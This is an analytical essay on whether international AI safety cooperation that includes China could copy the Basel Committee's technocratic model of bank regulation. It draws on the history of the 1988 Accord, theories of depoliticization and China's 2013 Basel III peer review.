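# Geopolitical rivalry and technocratic cooperation on AI: can AI safety be kept out of politics as banking rules were?

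## The question and the bodies it concerns

Since 2009, China has belonged to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets minimum rules for large international banks. In 2013 the other members rated China's version of those rules compliant. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. China is not a member of this network, where government institutes that test advanced AI models compare their methods.

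Since 2023 some people have proposed that governments manage the dangers of AI as they do those of banking, through quiet, regular work among technical officials. This work would have to include China to be of much use, because China is one of the two leading developers of AI. But Washington and Beijing both treat AI as a matter of national security. The question is whether that rules out the kind of cooperation bank supervisors achieved.

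### The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after disorder in currency and banking markets. The failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank, had exposed gaps between national supervisors. Christina Parajon Skinner tells this history in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection for which the company asked specialists what people could learn about AI from existing international bodies. When she wrote, the committee had 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

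Only central banks and authorities that directly supervise banks can be members of the Basel Committee, so countries send supervisors rather than diplomats. Under the Committee's *Charter*, each member sends one senior official, such as a head of banking supervision or a deputy governor, who has authority to commit the institution at home. These officials generally meet three times a year and decide by consensus. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, provides the secretariat in Basel. The Charter lists the importance of a country's banking sector to international financial stability as a criterion for admitting new members, and contains no test of political alignment. Political scientists call this a transgovernmental network, meaning regular cooperation between regulators or agencies of different states without going through foreign ministries.

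The committee's decisions have no legal force, and no treaty backs it. Members commit to write its standards into their own rules by an agreed date and to undergo peer review. Lawyers call this soft law, meaning international standards that states agree to follow without a binding treaty. In the United States, as Skinner explains, a Basel standard does not bind banks until American agencies have rewritten it and taken it through public rulemaking. Pressure to comply comes mainly from the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), which began in 2012. A team from several jurisdictions compares a member's rules with the standard, and the committee publishes the grade. Countries without a seat on the committee also widely adopt the standards, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*.

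The committee's best-known standards are capital requirements. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it need not repay on demand or at a fixed date, chiefly shareholders' money and past profits, and it is there to absorb losses. A capital requirement sets the least a bank must have in proportion to its risky assets. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to companies and the rules count those loans at their full value. The basic Basel minimum of 8 per cent then obliges the bank to fund $8 million of the loans with capital, while depositors and other lenders may supply the remaining $92 million. If borrowers default on $5 million and the bank recovers nothing, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors lose nothing. The bank now has $3 million of capital against $95 million of loans, when it needs $7.6 million, so it must raise fresh capital or shrink. (The actual rules give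 safer assets a lower weight and add buffers on top of the minimum.)

Countries have a reason to set this number together, because each would like safer banks but none wants to bear the cost alone. A government that required only 4 per cent would let its banks make twice as many loans on the same capital and undercut foreign rivals. Risky business would then drift towards those banks, which supervisors call regulatory arbitrage.

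The Financial Stability Board (FSB) looks beyond banks for weaknesses that could spread through the whole financial system, and it coordinates the response to them. The Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies that includes China and the United States, created it in 2009 during the financial crisis, according to the Atlantic Council's *Financial Stability Board's John Schindler on the prognosis for multilateralism*. Authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions take part, along with international financial institutions and groups of regulators, according to the FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). Unlike the Basel Committee, the FSB includes finance ministries, and the G20 has authority over it, at least formally. This makes it somewhat closer to elected politicians, though its standards are also soft law.

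Both bodies already discuss AI as a hazard to finance. In May 2026 members of the Basel Committee considered how frontier models, the most capable AI systems, might make cyber attacks on banks faster and larger. Chinese supervisors sit on the committee, so they were presumably part of that discussion. In October 2026 the FSB published practices for financial firms that adopt AI, as reported in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The Financial Stability Board (2026) had stated in the consultation version that it did not intend these practices as an international standard. None of this work sets rules for the companies that build the models.

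### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An institute typically gets access to a model by agreement with its developer, sometimes before release. Its staff test whether the model can do things that would help an attacker, such as finding flaws in software or solving problems in dangerous biology, and they try to get round the safeguards that should make it refuse. They report their findings to the developer and sometimes to the public. Scores depend heavily on the instructions, tools and number of attempts that testers give the model, so two institutes can reach different results on the same model. Institutes therefore have a practical reason to compare methods across borders.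 In April 2024 the British and American institutes announced an agreement to work together on research, standards and testing.

Most AI safety institutes cannot block a release or fine a company, though the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the European Union's AI Act, is an exception. The Basel Committee can manage without legal force because a supervisor who agrees to a capital standard in Basel can impose it on banks at home, or at least start the procedure for doing so. A typical AI safety institute can agree with its foreign counterparts on how to measure a danger, but somebody else has to decide what a company must do about it. A network of institutes would therefore fall some way short of a Basel Committee for AI even without any rivalry between states.

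### Two meanings of securitization

In finance, securitization means bundling loans, such as mortgages, into securities that investors can buy. Those securities spread losses through the financial system in 2008, and Basel standards contain detailed rules on them. In international relations, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Throughout the discussion of AI and national security, the word has this political meaning, which is the only one that bears on whether rival states can cooperate on AI.

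### Proposals to copy financial bodies

The most explicit plan came from the political analyst Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the company Inflection AI. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) called for "technoprudentialism", a name adapted from macroprudential policy, the branch of financial regulation that aims to keep the whole system stable. It proposed at least three international regimes: a scientific panel like the one that assesses climate change, an arrangement between the United States and China borrowing from arms control, and a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the FSB.

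The board would copy several things from finance. National regulators and international standard-setting bodies would support it, pooling their expertise to find weak points and contain a crisis before it spread. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies, much as regulators watch systemically important banks especially closely because their failure could bring down others. But Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted the board to have the authority to take down an extremely dangerous model that someone had uploaded, or to direct national authorities to do so. The FSB, on which they based the board, has no comparable power over banks, and governments that accept soft law on bank capital might well refuse to give the board such authority.

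*Technoprudentialism* (2023), from Bremmer's firm Eurasia Group, argues that financial governance operates "largely above normal politics and geopolitics" because everyone recognises how important a public good it is, and that AI governance should operate the same way. *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence*, from another of his companies, GZERO Media, says that the United States, China and Europe work together in the BIS, the International Monetary Fund and the FSB despite their conflicts because a breakdown in global finance would do all of them too much harm.

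This picture of finance may be too optimistic. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote in the *FSB Chair's foreword to the FSB Annual Report 2025* (2026) that multilateralism "is being tested". The comparison also fits poorly with Bremmer and Suleyman's account of AI, in which Washington and Beijing both see AI development as zero-sum and each fears its rival's lead more than any theoretical risk from the technology. If that is right, AI lacks the shared fear that kept finance out of politics. Bremmer and Suleyman's design partly allows for this. They assigned the contest between the two powers to the regime that borrows from arms control, and made the Geotechnology Stability Board responsible for responding to disruptions, including those caused by criminals and other non-state actors. They still wanted every major AI power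 inside all three regimes.

Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain, made a looser suggestion in a January 2024 interview with the *Financial Times*. *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation* (Prakash, 2024) reports that he called the degree of coordination on financial stability "really remarkable" and thought other fields could "to a certain extent" draw on the experience. In the reported remarks, he suggested carrying over the practice of coordinating but described no new institution, membership or voting rule. He had doubts even about coordinating, and said in the same interview that geopolitics was making common agreements more and more difficult to reach, according to Nairametrics' *Global banking watchdog warns on AI ahead of World Economic Forum* (2024).

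Verdict collected objections to his remarks from people in the technology business. Suneet Muru, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, thought that financial regulators mainly protect an existing system from harm, whereas AI regulators have to keep control of a development with large economic benefits. But bank lending also has large economic benefits, so this is not much of a difference. Luke Budka of the consultancy Definition made the better point that hundreds of thousands of language models already run on personal computers, and users can get new ones whatever their government decides. Supervisors can withhold a bank's licence or its access to payment systems, but someone who has downloaded a model needs neither. His objection is weaker for the most capable models, because a small number of companies train them in very large data centres, and those companies are about as easy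 to find as big banks.

Skinner described in most detail how the financial bodies work. Besides the BIS, the Basel Committee and the FSB, she covered the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the Group of Seven rich democracies set up in the 1980s to combat money laundering. In her account, these bodies serve four purposes. They harmonise basic standards to limit regulatory arbitrage, and they share information so that no national regulator has blind spots. They also build trust between officials, which helps in a crisis, and have members review one another's compliance and publicly name those that fall short. Each purpose has a fairly clear counterpart for AI. For instance, governments could agree on minimum tests before release and exchange reports of dangerous capabilities, and a review team could check whether a member runs the tests it has promised.

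She recommended the model with reservations. The bodies have been good at coordinating principles, but national legislatures never authorised them, outsiders can hardly find out who sits in the working groups, and special interests can capture the process because it is hidden from view. She concluded that the bodies need broad political support at home to last. This complicates any plan to keep AI safety out of politics, because working in private helps officials reach agreement but also gives legislators a reason to disown it.

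Microsoft drew a more modest lesson from the collection. Its executives Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton wrote in the foreword that choosing the most suitable institution mattered less than the functions AI governance has to perform. They drew on the FSB for the function of managing emerging risks to global stability. Microsoft sells AI across the world and would benefit from uniform rules, and Suleyman was also running an AI company when he proposed giving such companies a place in rule-making. These interests may help explain why both proposals leave so much room for industry, but they are not an argument against either one.

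Interest in a single body modelled on one predecessor faded fairly soon. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment working paper, instead forecast a patchwork of overlapping institutions and noted that few experts had examined how strategic rivalry would constrain them. The financial precedent has kept its appeal, however. In October 2026 a former G20 negotiator cited the creation of the FATF, in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, as evidence that governments can build a new body quickly when they want one. The idea of including China has also survived. In May 2026 OpenAI expressed support for a global AI body under American leadership with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

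### The argument against a Basel for AI

Against all these proposals stands a short argument:

1. Cooperation on banking rules worked because it had technocratic insulation: specialists negotiated and decided with little day-to-day interference from political leaders.
2. Such insulation fails once governments treat a subject as a matter of national security.
3. The United States and China now treat AI as a matter of national security.
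4. Therefore cooperation of the Basel kind with China on AI is unavailable.

The conclusion follows only if the first premise means that insulation was necessary for the banking rules and is necessary for AI. If insulation merely made agreement easier, losing it would make a Basel for AI harder to build, but not impossible. Bremmer's companies explained the success in finance differently, saying that no major power wanted the system to collapse. If shared fear was the cause, cooperation on AI would depend on whether Washington and Beijing come to fear the same accidents, and insulation might matter much less.

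The second and third premises can each be partly true. A government can take decisions about advanced chips away from its technical agencies and still let them work out how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. It can also treat military AI as a security matter while its bank supervisors discuss AI and cyber attacks with foreign colleagues in Basel, as they did in May 2026. Cooperation "of the Basel kind" can be partial too. The Basel Committee combines common minimum standards, published grades and regular meetings between officials who know one another, and a rival might accept the meetings but refuse the grades.

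## What it means to take a subject out of politics

Depoliticization means moving decisions, or the appearance of deciding, away from elected politicians and open dispute. *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (Wamsley, 2024) takes the founding definition from the political scientist Peter Burnham, who in 2001 described a way of governing that places "at one remove the political character of decision-making". A finance minister who sets interest rates gets the blame when mortgages become more expensive. If the minister hands that decision to an independent central bank, the bank gets most of the blame, though the minister may still choose the inflation target and appoint the governor. Governments can therefore keep much of their control while shedding much of the responsibility.

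*Depoliticisation* (Flinders and Buller, 2006) describes three ways a government can take a subject out of politics. A government can give a decision to an agency, bind itself to a published rule, such as a limit on borrowing, or try to persuade the public that no other decision was possible. Flinders and Buller call all three "arena-shifting" because they move the politics to a place where fewer people watch it, rather than ending it.

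In *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, Wood summarises a later scheme, developed with Matthew Flinders, that distinguishes three kinds of depoliticization. Governmental depoliticization is the kind Burnham had in mind, in which ministers pass decisions to technocrats or arm's-length bodies. Societal depoliticization happens when newspapers, interest groups and politicians stop discussing a subject, whoever formally decides it. In discursive depoliticization, people may still discuss a subject all the time, but they treat it as fate. Wood's example is talk about climate change that never suggests anyone could do anything about it.

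A subject can be depoliticized in one of these ways but not another. Wood mentions IVF treatment, whose ethics the public debates even where governments leave the decisions to others. AI safety is likely to resemble IVF more than bank capital, because a government can give the testing of models to a technical agency but can hardly stop people from talking about AI. According to Wamsley, Burnham himself objected that the wider definitions include too much. The governmental form matters most for the argument against a Basel for AI, since technocratic insulation is about how far political leaders interfere with specialists, though leaders may be less likely to interfere when the public isn't discussing the subject.

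Delegation, secrecy, neutrality and consensus often accompany depoliticization, but each can occur without it and without the others. The British Parliament delegates most planning decisions to elected local councils, which argue about them in public and often along party lines. A British chancellor prepares the Budget in secret, but it remains political, because the chancellor answers for it personally and the opposition attacks it. In January 2018 officials in Virginia settled a tied election to the state's House of Delegates by drawing a name from a bowl in front of cameras. The draw was neutral between the candidates, but it involved no expert judgement, the parties had fought over the count in court, and control of the chamber depended on the result. In 1997 United States senators reached a consensus in public, and in defence of a national interest, when they voted 95 to 0 against any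 climate treaty that spared developing countries from commitments or seriously harmed the American economy.

The Basel Committee combines delegation with closed meetings and decisions by consensus. Scholars have disagreed since the first capital standard about whether its rules are also neutral between countries.

### How insulation is supposed to produce agreement

The hope that technical work can get around political conflict is older than the Basel Committee. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked in Britain, argued that states should stop trying to write a constitution for the world and instead set up a separate body for each task, such as railways, shipping or aviation, with whatever members and powers the task required. He expected that as people came to depend on these common services, frontiers would matter less to them and war would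 seem more wasteful. This theory, known as functionalism, depends on a line between technical and political questions, and critics have objected that politicians draw that line and can move it. The second premise of the argument against a Basel for AI, that leaders take a question back from the specialists once they see a threat to the nation in it, is a version of this objection.

Mitrany said little about why specialists would agree when politicians could not. Later writers offered explanations, which can be combined into a sequence of steps.

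Taking a subject out of politics begins with shared training among experts. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas introduced the term "epistemic community" to a wide audience in a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. The term refers to a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Politicians ask experts for advice on problems they do not understand. If the experts in several capitals belong to the same community, their governments get similar advice and their policies converge without much bargaining. *Understanding the epistemic sources of regulatory convergence* (2026), a conference paper on financial policy in Germany, describes a similar process in which central banks that work in a scientific manner can become "unwitting agents of convergence". This gradual drift does not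 show that officials of rival states could strike a bargain that requires one side to give something up.

Repeated closed meetings are supposed to help officials reach bargains. Officials who meet every few months learn who keeps promises, and anyone who breaks one must soon face the same colleagues. Because the meetings are closed, they can also try out a concession without immediate publicity. In 1974 Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye drew attention to such transgovernmental relations, which they defined as those that cabinets and chief executives do not closely control. Anne-Marie Slaughter built on their work in *A New World Order* (2004). In her account, a state acts abroad through its separate parts, and regulators, judges and legislators each form networks with their foreign counterparts. Regulators in these networks exchange information, help one another enforce national laws and bring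 their rules closer together. They comply partly to protect their reputation among their peers.

Technical vocabulary keeps outsiders away and can turn a quarrel between countries into a question of measurement. The 1988 Basel Accord, for example, required banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, after multiplying each asset by a "risk weight". Oatley explains in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that the weight was 100 per cent for a loan to a company, 50 per cent for a mortgage and zero for a loan to the government of a country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. A bank therefore needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company, $4 for a mortgage of the same size and nothing for a loan to one of these governments. These weights favour some borrowers over others. A legislature might have argued for months about whether to subsidise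 home buyers or rich governments in this way, but few people argue about a table of risk weights.

Voters rarely follow capital rules, so politicians have little to gain by interfering, but banks follow the rules very closely. *The political economy of financial regulation* reports that a regulator was 30 per cent more likely to oppose a proposed rule if its country's leading bank opposed it. The effect came from regulators who had earlier worked in large banks, and the opinions of smaller banks made no difference. Lall (2009) likewise used regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, to explain why the second Basel Accord of 2004 did not make banking safer. When the public pays little attention, officials face less pressure from voters but may be more exposed to pressure from the firms they regulate. For AI, those firms would be the handful of companies that build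 the most capable models.

The last step is to give officials the discretion to apply at home what they agree abroad. Bank supervisors have this discretion, but most AI safety institutes do not. Without it, the supervisors' agreements in Basel could have no effect.

Together these steps explain fairly well how officials who want a common rule can arrive at one, but not why a government whose banks profit from lax rules would want a common rule. The history of the 1988 Accord is mostly about the second question.

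### The making of the 1988 Accord

In the early 1980s, several Latin American governments could no longer service their debts. According to Oatley, the nine largest American commercial banks had lent 140 per cent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil alone. A loss of about 71 cents on each dollar of those loans would have left the nine banks with no capital. The American government wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend the debtors money to keep paying. To do this, the IMF needed more funds, including $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress approved the money but demanded in return that banks face stricter regulation and hold more capital.

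The banks objected that they were losing business to foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones, whose supervisors required less capital. Congress then linked higher requirements at home to an international agreement on capital. The supervisors who negotiated that agreement were therefore partly carrying out an assignment from politicians.

Talks among the Group of Ten, whose central banks had set up the Basel Committee, moved slowly until the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England made a deal of their own. According to Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, the two central banks agreed to define capital in the same way, to weight assets by risk, and to count commitments that do not appear on a bank's balance sheet, such as guarantees. Intense negotiations among the rest of the Group of Ten followed at once. By some accounts, Simmons notes, Japan, West Germany and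 France accepted the Anglo-American framework with minor changes because they feared that their banks might otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London. In December 1987 the central bankers adopted guidelines that banks were to meet by 1992, and the committee issued the final Accord in July 1988. By the end of 1993 the international banks of the Group of Ten held more capital than the minimum, often much more.

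Ethan Kapstein interviewed many of the people involved, and in *Between power and purpose* (Kapstein, 1992) he attributed the agreement partly to the power of the United States and Britain and partly to a purpose that the two countries shared. This is not quite an explanation from shared expertise, which would require central bankers to have understood the danger in the same way and worked out the remedy together. Although Kapstein was writing in the same special issue as Haas, he did not claim that central bankers were an epistemic community in Haas's sense. They agreed from early on that a run on one international bank could cause a worldwide catastrophe, but they did not at first agree on what to do about it.

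Kapstein's finding also bears on the rival explanation from Ian Bremmer's companies, that cooperation on finance works because every major power fears a collapse. The central bankers had that fear for several years before they reached an accord. That fear may have been necessary, but something else was needed to produce a rule.

In *Redistributive Cooperation*, Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue that domestic politics, rather than any failure of the international market, led Washington to propose the Basel Accord, and that the Accord was meant to shift income from Japanese to American commercial banks. In their view, the agreement offered no joint gains, and other governments accepted it only after the United States used its power in financial markets to rule out the old situation, in which each country set its own rules.

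The Accord's own text partly supports them. One of its two stated aims, which the Cato Institute quotes, was "diminishing an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks". But a rule can level competition without being meant to take money from the Japanese. In the negotiations, Japan also won a rule that let banks count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, which helped Japanese banks because they owned a great many shares in a booming market. If the Americans aimed to handicap Japanese banks, they accepted much weaker terms than they could have wanted.

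Singer (2004), in *Capital Rules*, also considered domestic pressure, but from the side of regulators, whom he treated as agents who must keep their legislature satisfied. A regulator who leaves capital requirements too low will be in trouble when banks fail, and one who raises them alone will hear from legislators that foreign banks are taking business. An international standard addresses both problems by raising requirements for foreign banks too. Singer therefore expected regulators to seek one when confidence in their financial firms is falling and competition from less regulated foreign firms is growing, as happened to American bank supervisors in the 1980s.

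He compared the Accord with the talks between 1988 and 1992 on capital for securities firms, which trade and underwrite shares and bonds. Those talks failed after the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to agree. Securities regulators were also specialists who met in private and discussed something few voters had heard of, so insulation from politics is not enough to produce agreement. A similar contrast appeared after the 2008 financial crisis. *Post-crisis reforms in banking* points out that governments agreed on international standards for capital, liquidity and winding up failed banks, but not for the structure of banks, such as whether to separate trading from ordinary lending.

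Simmons disagreed with Oatley and Nabors mainly about how American power worked. She started from the size of the American and British financial markets. About 85 per cent of foreign exchange transactions involved the dollar. British or American officials had chaired the Basel Committee for nineteen of the years since 1974, and no German, French or Japanese official ever had. A country in that position can change its rules to suit itself and see how others react. The outcome depends on whether foreign regulators have a reason to copy the new rule, and on how much it hurts the dominant country if they don't.

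Countries have a reason to copy bank capital standards adopted elsewhere. A bank lending to another bank cannot easily judge how sound it is, and knowing that the borrower meets a capital standard helps. Once the main financial centres had a standard, Simmons argued, a country that stayed below it risked a reputation for poor supervision. She quotes the governor of Australia's central bank, who said that banks outside the standard risked "being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions". The United States could then rely mostly on market pressure to persuade other countries, and the committee mainly had to explain the standard and help them apply it. Where lax rules attract business, as with money laundering, she would expect open political pressure and an institution able to exert that pressure.

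More than 100 countries eventually adopted the Accord's standards, although most had taken no part in negotiating them. This fits Simmons's account better than the claim that the Accord merely moved income from one country's banks to another's. It does not prove that everybody gained, because, as Simmons says, smaller financial centres might have preferred that the United States had never changed its rules, and copying them was the best response once it had.

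Daniel Drezner generalised the argument from market size in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). He argued that governments with very large domestic markets decide whether a global standard comes about, because foreign firms need access to their customers. If the great economic powers agree, they choose whatever forum suits them, and a small club like the Basel Committee lets them settle the terms before others join. If they disagree, he expected rival standards, each with its own followers. This is discouraging for AI, because China is both a very large market and a leading producer. In 1987 the United States and Britain could settle the outline of a banking rule between themselves and expect others to follow, but no two friendly governments could expect China to follow an AI rule made that way today.

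Simmons's argument gives a little more reason for hope. If business customers came to distrust AI models that had not passed a recognised test, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to pass it, whatever their government thought of Washington. But if customers mostly want the cheapest model, or one that refuses fewer requests, developers have a commercial reason not to pass it.

### Setting a standard and maintaining it

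A defender of the first premise can accept most of this and still reply that, although power explains who sets a standard, officials can maintain it because they are insulated from politics. They have to interpret the definition of capital, deal with new kinds of asset and notice when banks have found a way round the rules, and they would get very little done if they needed fresh instructions from a president or a parliament every time. On this view, the Anglo-American deal was part of founding the regime, and the committee's routine work is the better model for AI.

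British medicine offers some evidence that a body insulated from politicians can withstand political pressure. The government set up the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) in 1999 so that politicians would not decide which drugs the health service should pay for. In 2005 trial results suggested that Herceptin, already used for advanced cases of an aggressive breast cancer, could halve the rate at which the disease returned in patients treated early. Newspapers and patients' groups demanded that ministers approve it immediately. Wood (2015), in *Depoliticisation, Resilience and the Herceptin Post-Code Lottery Crisis*, drew on sixteen interviews, government documents and press coverage, and found that ministers did not intervene in the appraisal. He credited strict procedures, which gave the health department few chances to interfere, and an informal habit of deferring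 to scientific expertise.

So a subject can be insulated from politics even when the public knows about it, which is encouraging for AI testing. But NICE approved early treatment with Herceptin in 2006, so ministers never had to defend an unpopular refusal. The case also involved only one country, whose government had created the procedures and could have overruled them but chose not to. Between countries, each government has to make that choice separately and trust the others to do the same.

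The Basel Committee's record only partly supports the reply. When the Committee set out to revise the 1988 Accord, the old disputes came back. According to Oatley, German authorities delayed publication of the proposals to protect an advantage that the original rules gave German banks. The United States and European governments fought over whether banks could use their own internal ratings to set risk weights, because American banks were more used to such ratings. National interests were as visible in this maintenance of the rules as they had been in 1987.

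The regime has also lasted for reasons that have little to do with insulation from politics. Ortino's *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* points to inertia, since replacing a whole system of rules is much harder than amending it, and to the speed and flexibility of soft law. The market pressure that Simmons described also continues, because lenders see a bank below the standard as weak. Insulation probably helps with the daily work, but it is only one of several reasons the regime has lasted, and nobody has shown that the others depend on it.

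The first premise is therefore weaker than it looks. Bank regulators were insulated from politics when they cooperated, but Congress had pushed them into cooperating, and the two governments with the largest financial markets brought the others along. The Accord also did not test whether such insulation can hold between enemies, because every country that negotiated it either had a defence treaty with the United States or, like Sweden and Switzerland, was neutral. Officials could leave foreign policy out of the negotiations because their governments had no serious military quarrel. Japan and the United States competed hard over banking in the 1980s, but neither had to consider whether the other's banks might help to defeat it in a war.

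## China in the Basel Committee: what its compliance shows

In March 2009 the Basel Committee invited China and Russia to join, along with Australia, Brazil, India, Korea and Mexico (Basel Committee, 2009). China and Russia became the first members with which the United States might plausibly go to war. China's record since then is the best evidence from banking on whether and why a rival power will follow technical rules that Western officials designed.

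Political leaders started the expansion. In November 2008, two months after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the G20 heads of government met in Washington and called on the main financial standard-setting bodies to review their membership. Nout Wellink, the Dutch central banker who then chaired the Basel Committee, said its invitations acted on that call. In the same week as those invitations, the forerunner of the Financial Stability Board planned to invite every G20 country it lacked, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper. In June the Basel Committee (2009) invited the G20 countries it still lacked, which were Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, along with the financial centres of Hong Kong and Singapore.

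The supervisors had their own reasons to agree. Investment Executive reported that Wellink hoped more members would improve the "global reach and acceptance" of the standards. An article on the trade site Risk.net, *Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia join Basel Committee*, described China's seat as recognition that it was hurrying to apply the second Basel Accord to its internationally active banks. That may explain why China joined three months before Argentina. But by the summer every country in the G20 had a seat, whatever the state of its banking rules, so G20 membership seems to have mattered more than the supervisors' opinion of each applicant.

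Seven years earlier, few people would have expected China to do well under the Committee's rules. In 2002 none of its major banks met even the 1988 standard, and at some of them bad loans exceeded a tenth of the whole balance sheet, according to *Chinese finance comes of age* (The Japan Times, 2011), written by a member of the Chinese regulator's international advisory council. The government then created the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) in 2003, put public money into the large banks and sold shares in them. Banks that met the 1988 standard held 0.6 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2003 and 99.9 per cent at the end of 2008, according to the CBRC's own figures, cited in *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response* (Walter, 2014).

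### The 2013 review

Basel III is the set of stricter standards that the Committee agreed after the financial crisis. China put its version into force on 1 January 2013, and that month the Committee began to review it under the RCAP, its peer review programme. Luigi Federico Signorini of the Bank of Italy led a team of six technical experts. The CBRC first assessed itself. The team then compared the Chinese rules with the Basel text, mostly in English translation, and visited Beijing to question the CBRC, the central bank, several commercial banks and two accounting firms. Other reviewers commented on the findings before the Committee published them.

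The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) explains how the team graded the rules. The team divided them into 14 components, such as the definition of capital or the treatment of credit risk, and counted only documents that legally bound the banks. A component was "compliant" if it met every minimum provision and had no material differences from the Basel text. It was "largely compliant" if it missed only minor provisions, with limited effect on financial stability or fair competition. The two lower grades, "materially non-compliant" and "non-compliant", were for gaps that could do serious or severe damage to financial stability or fair competition.

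The team used its judgement mainly to decide which differences from the Basel rules were material. It estimated how far each difference could distort banks' capital ratios, now or in the future, using data that the CBRC collected from 12 banks with about 80 per cent of the country's banking assets. The burden of proof was on the CBRC to show that a difference was not material. China got no credit for rules stricter than the Basel minimum, so it could not use them to offset weaker rules elsewhere.

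Loans between banks show how this worked. Suppose a Chinese bank lent 100 million yuan to another Chinese bank for a year. The Chinese rules gave the loan a fixed risk weight of 25 per cent, so it counted as 25 million yuan. The Basel rules based the weight on the Chinese government's credit rating, which at the time meant 20 per cent, so the same loan counted as 20 million. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, the lender needed 2 million yuan of capital under the Chinese rules and 1.6 million under the Basel rules. The Chinese rules were therefore stricter, but if rating agencies downgraded the Chinese government, the Basel weight would rise to 50 per cent and the requirement to 4 million yuan, while the Chinese requirement would stay at 2 million.

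The CBRC calculated that, after a downgrade, the rule would overstate the capital ratios of the six largest banks by about 0.15 percentage points. It told the team that it was willing to revise the rule if China's rating changed significantly, but the team still marked the component down to "largely compliant". Moody's and Standard & Poor's each lowered China's rating by one notch in 2017, yet the 25 per cent weight stayed in force until new capital rules replaced it in January 2024. The gap was too small to endanger the banks. However, China did not close it promptly, even though the peer reviewers had found it, published it and obtained an assurance about it.

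The other component that fell short was public disclosure. For example, Chinese rules did not explicitly require banks to break down their impaired loans by industry. The Basel Committee's *China's implementation of Basel III* (2013) rated the remaining 12 components, and the Chinese framework overall, as compliant.

China earned part of this result during the review, when the CBRC corrected about 90 points that did not match the Basel text. It made many of these corrections in four notices issued on 19 July 2013, the review team's deadline for counting changes. One notice covered banks' dealings with clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, and another clarified the capital rules through questions and answers. The Basel Committee acknowledged that the notices had improved the final grade. The peer review worked largely as intended, because the CBRC responded to its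 foreign examiners' findings by fixing its rules.

### Later grades, and the grades of others

The Committee gave lower grades to its older members. In December 2014 it graded the American version of Basel III "largely compliant" and the European Union's "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. European legislators had exempted many derivatives contracts with companies, pension funds and governments from one of the capital charges. The Basel rules for bundled loans used credit ratings, which Congress had forbidden American regulators to rely on.

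These grades suggest that the reviewers did not favour their countries' allies. Europeans held many of the Committee's seats and an Italian had led the team that examined China, yet the European Union did worst of the three. But the comparison makes China look somewhat better than it should, because its banks did simpler business. The CBRC banned some kinds of complex trading outright, and no Chinese bank supported programmes of short-term debt backed by bundled loans, which had caused large losses in the West. Where China had no rule for a product that did not exist there, the team usually judged the gap immaterial. American and European regulators had to write rules for all these products, so they had more chances to depart from the standard.

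China continued to get good grades. In November 2019 the Basel Committee rated its rules on large exposures and stable funding "compliant", according to the *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2019). The large exposures rules limit what a bank may lend to one borrower or group of connected borrowers, so that a single failure cannot bring it down. The stable funding rule requires banks to finance long-term assets with money that lenders are unlikely to withdraw within a year. In January 2024 China began applying the last part of Basel III, which the Committee had agreed in 2017. China missed the Committee's deadline by a year but started a year before the European Union, and American agencies still had only a proposal.

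### What a grade leaves out

All these grades cover only the text of the rules. The 2013 team did not examine whether individual banks had enough capital, whether they classified their loans honestly or whether the CBRC supervised them well. A bank can appear to meet even a well-written capital rule by hiding its losses. A bank with 8 million yuan of capital against 100 million of loans, 5 million of which have gone bad, can still report a capital ratio of 8 per cent if its managers classify the bad loans as sound.

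Something like this happened at Baoshang Bank in Inner Mongolia, which the Chinese authorities took over in May 2019, six months before the Basel Committee gave China's rules on large exposures its top grade. A central bank official later wrote that the bank's controlling shareholder, the conglomerate Tomorrow Holdings, had borrowed about 156 billion yuan from it through shell companies and that all the loans had gone bad. Much of the lending predated the new rules, but a limit on lending to one group cannot protect a bank whose owner hides which borrowers belong to that group.

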